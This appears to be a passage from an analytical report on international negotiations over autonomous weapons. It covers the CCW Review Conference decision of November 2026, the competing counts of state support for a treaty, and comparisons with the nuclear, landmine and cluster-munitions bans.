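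Britain, France and Germany were less committal. Britain asked for a new mandate that built on the report and preserved consensus, and did not mention negotiations. France said the mandate "could be" one for negotiations, but was ready to accept something else. It wanted experts to do more work on subjects the report had left out, such as legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Germany looked forward to work on a "meaningful instrument" but did not specify its legal form. France and Germany had also joined Belgium and Singapore in a paper on the options, which ranged from continuing the existing discussions to having a majority of parties call a negotiating conference.

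The United States praised the September report and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year and specialist subgroups. Its working paper of 4 November, as described in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), proposed five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding instrument. The Americans argued that states could adopt and update nonbinding rules faster as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. They also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians, and that nobody had shown the weapons to be inherently indiscriminate.

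The argument about speed is reasonable, since updating a treaty can take years. The objection to separate regimes is weaker, because each CCW protocol already binds only the states that have accepted it. As for the benefits to civilians, a two-tier treaty would allow systems that people can control, so the two sides disagree mainly about where to set the limits and whether to make them law.

Russia wanted the experts' group to continue as a forum for discussion. India also favoured further discussion and suggested that states use the group to compare how they were applying the agreed elements at home.

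Austria tried to build political pressure before the Review Conference. On 23 September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with Nigeria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, the ICRC and others. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, told the audience that the conference "must now decide to begin negotiations", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

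### The decision of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. He also says that the conference never formally adopted its agenda and did all its work informally. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes a smaller disruption, in which some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

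On the conference's last night, delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Rauf reported that they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Rauf added that Russia had insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

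The verb "elaborate" may matter less than it seems. The General Assembly used it in 2019 when it set up a committee to write a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that treaty in 2024. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the CCW's parties promised only an "instrument", which could be a protocol or a political declaration.

The new mandate still goes further than the old one. The experts previously had to draft only elements of an instrument, and now they must draft the instrument itself. Two years is also closer to the one year the campaign wanted than to the American five. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni said the work should establish which weapons international law can forbid and which it can regulate. This is the two-tier approach, although the wording for it had been dropped from the mandate. But because the parties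 kept the consensus requirement, Russia or the United States can still prevent the instrument from being binding, or from being adopted at all.

Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement in a divided world. The campaign said the "watered-down mandate" offered no clear path to a treaty, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". On 18 November, while the talks were still under way, the ICRC had urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

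The result was a partial success by the standard Austria had set in September. Austria had asked for work towards a concrete outcome with a clear aim, and the parties agreed to produce an instrument by a fixed date. Austria had also asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, but did not get one.

### How many states support a treaty?

Four figures for state support were in circulation by the end of 2026, all published by the campaign. They measure different things, and the largest is the least informative about support for a treaty.

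The 163 votes in October 2026 were for a resolution, and such a vote can commit a government to little. A state could support the 2025 text, for example, simply because it wanted the Geneva experts to finish their work. The campaign's own records list 130 states as favouring a binding instrument, so at least 33 of the governments that voted for the 2026 resolution had not declared support for one.

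The figure of 130 states is the best guide to general support for a treaty, up from 86 in February 2023 and "more than 120" in May 2025. Automated Decision Research compiles it from statements that governments have made, individually or in groups, since its monitoring began. A state can be on the list without having said which weapons it would ban or where it would negotiate. If van Rooijen is right that about a dozen states are opposed, some fifty UN members have not taken a clear position.

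The 76 states had made a more specific commitment, to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text. Automated Decision Research counted 46 by the end of 2025, another 26 in March 2026 and four more when Brazil updated its statement. Some had not explicitly endorsed a binding instrument, so the 76 are not simply the most committed members of the 130. The versions of the text they endorsed also predated the September cuts. Several states, including Brazil and Mexico, later confirmed that the shorter version was acceptable, but the total does not show that all 76 agreed.

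Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, more than the 65 currently needed for a majority. Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of parties to have the UN Secretary-General call a conference to negotiate a protocol. The campaign recommended this route if consensus failed, and Panama wanted to explore it. But Brazil's group had said only that it was ready to negotiate within the CCW, and had not promised to outvote other parties. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the discussions outside the convention.

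Stop Killer Robots published the last count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, in the middle of the Review Conference. It covers states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. The total is lower than 130 probably because it covers only the CCW's 128 parties. If so, support had not fallen, and about three-quarters of the parties were willing to consider binding rules. Reuters also reported that around 100 countries had backed binding rules.

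## How far did the coalition follow the model of the nuclear ban?

The coalition for a treaty on autonomous weapons repeated most of the steps that led to the nuclear ban treaty, often with the same governments. But it has not obtained a General Assembly mandate to negotiate a treaty by majority vote, which is what made the nuclear ban possible. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to ban, because many more countries could want them.

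### How states won the nuclear ban

The nuclear ban grew out of frustration with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons but obliges every member to pursue disarmament. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which is supposed to negotiate new agreements, had been deadlocked since 1996. Like the CCW, it decides by consensus, so the nuclear powers could block any proposal they opposed.

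In 2010, at the ICRC's urging, the NPT's members expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Sixteen states followed up with a joint statement in May 2012. Support for later versions rose to 125 states in October 2013, 155 a year later and 159 in April 2015. Switzerland, South Africa, New Zealand and Austria each delivered a version of the statement.

Meanwhile, three governments held conferences on the subject. Kmentt described them in an article in *The human cost of nuclear weapons* (2015), an issue of the ICRC's journal. Norway's conference in Oslo in March 2013 drew 127 states and dealt only with the facts of what a nuclear explosion would do and whether anyone could help the victims. The NPT's five nuclear powers boycotted it, and Kmentt thought the boycott only strengthened the initiative. Mexico's conference in Nayarit in February 2014 drew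 146 states. Participants also heard testimony from survivors and discussed the risk of accidents, and the Mexican chair closed by calling for a diplomatic process towards a treaty.

This made things harder for Austria, which was to host the third conference that December. Allies of the United States that rely on its nuclear protection wanted to know if Austria intended to start treaty talks, and Austria assured them that it did not. Austrian diplomats also persuaded the United States to attend, and Britain followed. In all, 158 states came to Vienna.

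The Austrian chair's summary recorded both majority and minority views, as promised, and therefore offered no political way forward. So Austria issued a separate national document, the Austrian Pledge, which Kmentt had drafted. In it, Austria promised to work with others to "fill the legal gap" for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons. More than 70 states had endorsed the Pledge by the time the NPT's members met in New York in April 2015. The four-week conference ended without an agreement, but by then 109 states had endorsed the Pledge, now renamed the Humanitarian Pledge.

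The Pledge did not specify how states should negotiate. In 2016 a UN working group recommended that the General Assembly authorise talks on a ban, and in December the Assembly did so by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, presided over the negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, which entered into force in January 2021.

In his 2021 book, which IPPNW's *The back story of the ban treaty* (2022) quotes at length, Kmentt argued that voting rules matter because delegations have more reason to compromise when others can outvote them, whereas a strict consensus rule encourages a "veto-mindset". However, the nuclear-armed states boycotted the ban talks, so the negotiators never tested this argument on their main opponents.

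Kmentt gave others much of the credit. According to *Reviving Hopes for Nuclear Disarmament* (Gibbons, 2021), he treated Norway's funding of anti-nuclear groups in the early 2010s as the initiative's "operational launch". He also wrote that there would have been no treaty without the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which had turned the Pledge into an effective campaign tool. IPPNW, the international physicians' organisation that launched ICAN, had an interest in quoting this praise, but it was quoting Kmentt's own words.

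### Who compared the two efforts

Campaigners drew the comparison with the nuclear ban as soon as the first regional conference ended. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* described the call from Belén as "reminiscent" of the conferences that had built momentum for the ban. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, belongs to Stop Killer Robots and had sent its head of campaigns to Costa Rica, so it was not a neutral observer. The Future of Life Institute (2023), whose president also attended, thought the conference was "gradually sidelining" the Geneva talks. That was wrong, at least up to 2026, because governments kept meeting in Geneva.

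Schallenberg, the foreign minister, made the best-known Austrian comparison with nuclear weapons when he told the 2024 Vienna conference that this was "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation". J. Robert Oppenheimer was the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs. When Weiss asked him in *At the Crossroads* what the comparison meant, Kmentt answered that Oppenheimer and Einstein had warned about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that leading AI experts were now giving similar warnings while prevention was still possible. The remark was therefore about acting in time, and did not explain how to get a treaty.

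Weiss also asked whether the conference meant a treaty would soon follow, given Kmentt's part in the nuclear ban. Kmentt replied that the challenge was to move from discussion to negotiation, and did not present the nuclear ban as a plan to follow.

Speakers at a meeting in the British Parliament in February 2025 came closer to doing so. According to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, they suggested holding talks outside the UN or finding a government to sponsor the process, and compared this with the nuclear ban. The landmine ban would have been a better comparison for talks outside the UN, since states negotiated the nuclear ban under the General Assembly. Kmentt was on the panel, but the campaign does not attribute the suggestion to him. He argued that Western states should not wait for Russia and China.

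### The two efforts step by step

| Step | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statements | 16 states in 2012, 159 in 2015 | 70 states in 2022 |
| Conferences outside the blocked forum | Oslo (127 states), Nayarit (146), Vienna (158) | Five regional conferences, then Vienna (144 states) |
| Main partners | ICRC and ICAN | ICRC and Stop Killer Robots |
| Growing list of supporters | Humanitarian Pledge: over 70 states in early 2015, 120 by the middle of the year | States favouring a binding instrument: 86 in early 2023, 130 by late 2026 |
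| Mandate to negotiate a treaty by majority vote | General Assembly, December 2016 | None |
| Treaty | Adopted in July 2017 | None |

Many of the governments were the same. Seven of the eleven countries that introduced the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons had also sponsored a 2015 paper intended to turn the findings of the nuclear conferences into NPT commitments. The seven were Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and Switzerland. Some of the experts were also the same. Patricia Lewis, who spoke on Kmentt's panel in Vienna in 2024, had co-written a study of nuclear near-misses that Chatham House presented at Nayarit.

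This is good evidence of shared experience, but the method is older than the nuclear ban. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges* traces the nuclear initiative to the campaign against cluster munitions, which had brought many of the campaigners and officials together. Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended all three earlier bans, on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, as models for leaving the CCW. The coalition on autonomous weapons could have learned the method from any of them.

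The coalition also followed the steps in a different order. The states behind the nuclear initiative were slow to name a treaty as their goal. Many hesitated about a ban until late in the process, and ICAN had to give friendly governments time to accept the idea. On autonomous weapons, the Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty at the first regional conference. Austria changed its approach too. In 2014 it promised that its Vienna conference would not start a diplomatic process. In 2024, according to Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, Schallenberg hoped that the "spirit of Vienna" would be "the starting point of a process" to negotiate new law. Governments had by then discussed autonomous weapons for ten years, so there was probably little to gain from being vague about the aim.

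The 2024 conference produced a chair's summary but no separate pledge. The closest equivalent to the Humanitarian Pledge is Brazil's joint statement, but that was an offer to negotiate within the CCW.

None of Austria's four General Assembly resolutions authorised treaty negotiations. Austria may well have had the votes, since the 130 states that favour a binding instrument outnumber the 113 that voted for the nuclear mandate. But a government can want a treaty and still oppose taking it out of the CCW. The coalition also has more to lose by leaving, because its supporters include NATO members, and no NATO country has joined the nuclear ban. Article 36 lists Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands among the states that have backed a legally binding instrument, although Germany left the legal form open in September 2026. To keep these states' support, Austria probably had to give the Geneva talks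 every chance to succeed.

### How autonomous weapons differ from nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Most parties to the nuclear ban had already renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they gave up little militarily by joining. Kmentt acknowledged to a South-East Asian audience in April 2026 that autonomous weapons are different. They "are not WMD" (weapons of mass destruction), and many of their components also have civilian uses. A government that joins a treaty on them may give up weapons it could otherwise afford to buy.

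Autonomous weapons are also harder to identify than nuclear weapons. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference may lie in the software, which the owner can change after an inspection. The nuclear ban prohibits all nuclear weapons, whatever their owners plan to do with them, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to separate the systems it prohibits from those it only regulates.

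In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers. They concluded that the campaign's strategy of seeking a treaty in the CCW was unlikely to work because it copied earlier successes and did not suit this kind of weapon. The two-tier approach answers part of this criticism because it no longer seeks to ban every autonomous weapon, but it also leaves negotiators with much more to define.

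Another difference is that the nuclear conferences could hear from survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests, whereas advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly have to warn of future harm. Even after a strike in Ukraine or Gaza, it can be hard to establish whether a person chose the target.

Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, argues that weapons are much easier to prohibit before anyone uses them, and points out that the nuclear ban took almost 72 years. Although that shows how hard a late ban can be, it doesn't show that an early one is easy. Blinding lasers are a better precedent, because the CCW's parties banned them in 1995, before they had become established weapons. But they did so by consensus, so the example also supports the case for staying in Geneva.

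A law journal article, *What We Talk About When We Talk About Killer Robots*, predicts that any treaty will follow an earlier stage of nuclear history than the ban and start with non-proliferation. This would address Kmentt's worry about armed groups obtaining the weapons. But nuclear non-proliferation depends on controlling uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to produce, and a cheap drone built from commercial parts needs no equivalent material.

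### Would a treaty without the military powers work?

The sceptics' best argument is the nuclear ban's record. By late 2026, 101 countries had joined the treaty or were joining it, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). They did not include any of the nine nuclear-armed states, any NATO country, Japan, South Korea or Australia. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the treaty's first review conference, which opened on 30 November, agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that the treaty was not winning over the states that matter.

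Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, then a research intern at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), saw a similar danger for autonomous weapons. In a 2024 commentary, summarised in VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024), he read the Vienna conference as an attempt to make states break with the existing talks. He warned that going ahead without the more hesitant governments could fatally damage those talks and produce a treaty with little practical effect. He wanted supporters to stay in the talks and seek a more lenient binding treaty alongside stricter voluntary measures.

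Hoppenbrouwers was right that Austria wanted to move faster, but "break" is too strong a word for what followed, since Austria kept working in the CCW. His alternative has not been fully tried, but 2026 was discouraging because supporters accepted a weaker text and still got no promise of a binding result. He had acknowledged that his approach might fail even if states followed it as well as they could.

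Supporters of a treaty reply that it can be useful before the major powers join. Gibbons points out that the negotiators of the nuclear ban wanted to stigmatise the weapons as part of a longer effort, and that none of them expected the treaty to eliminate the weapons quickly. In the ICRC's *Towards a humanitarian ban on nuclear weapons* (2016), Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 argued that a ban could have normative and practical effects without every state taking part at first. In her *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation* (2024), she urged states to negotiate where a militarised minority could not block them, and warned that military practice would otherwise set the norms.

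This argument may be stronger for autonomous weapons than for nuclear ones, because there will be an international market for them, as there never was for nuclear warheads. If Kmentt is right that manufacturers will sell autonomous weapons cheaply around the world, many of the treaty's supporters are potential customers. A manufacturer in a country outside the treaty would lose sales if 130 governments refused to buy systems that nobody could adequately control.

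Canada led the independent negotiations that produced the 1997 ban on landmines, and Norway led those that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* argues that such processes, outside forums that require consensus, have produced the strongest weapons bans, while the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons still allows armies to burn enemy soldiers. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Even so, Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, saying the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The treaty was probably only one reason, since the United States had also just held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia over the war in Yemen.

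But the stigma against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions has not prevented their use in a major war. Russia has used both extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending landmines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. By the end of February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

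These five countries joined the landmine ban even though Russia never did, and left when they came to fear an invasion. They withdrew openly instead of secretly breaking the rules, which suggests that they still took the treaty seriously. But a government with a hostile neighbour could reason the same way about autonomous weapons, and might never join a treaty on them.
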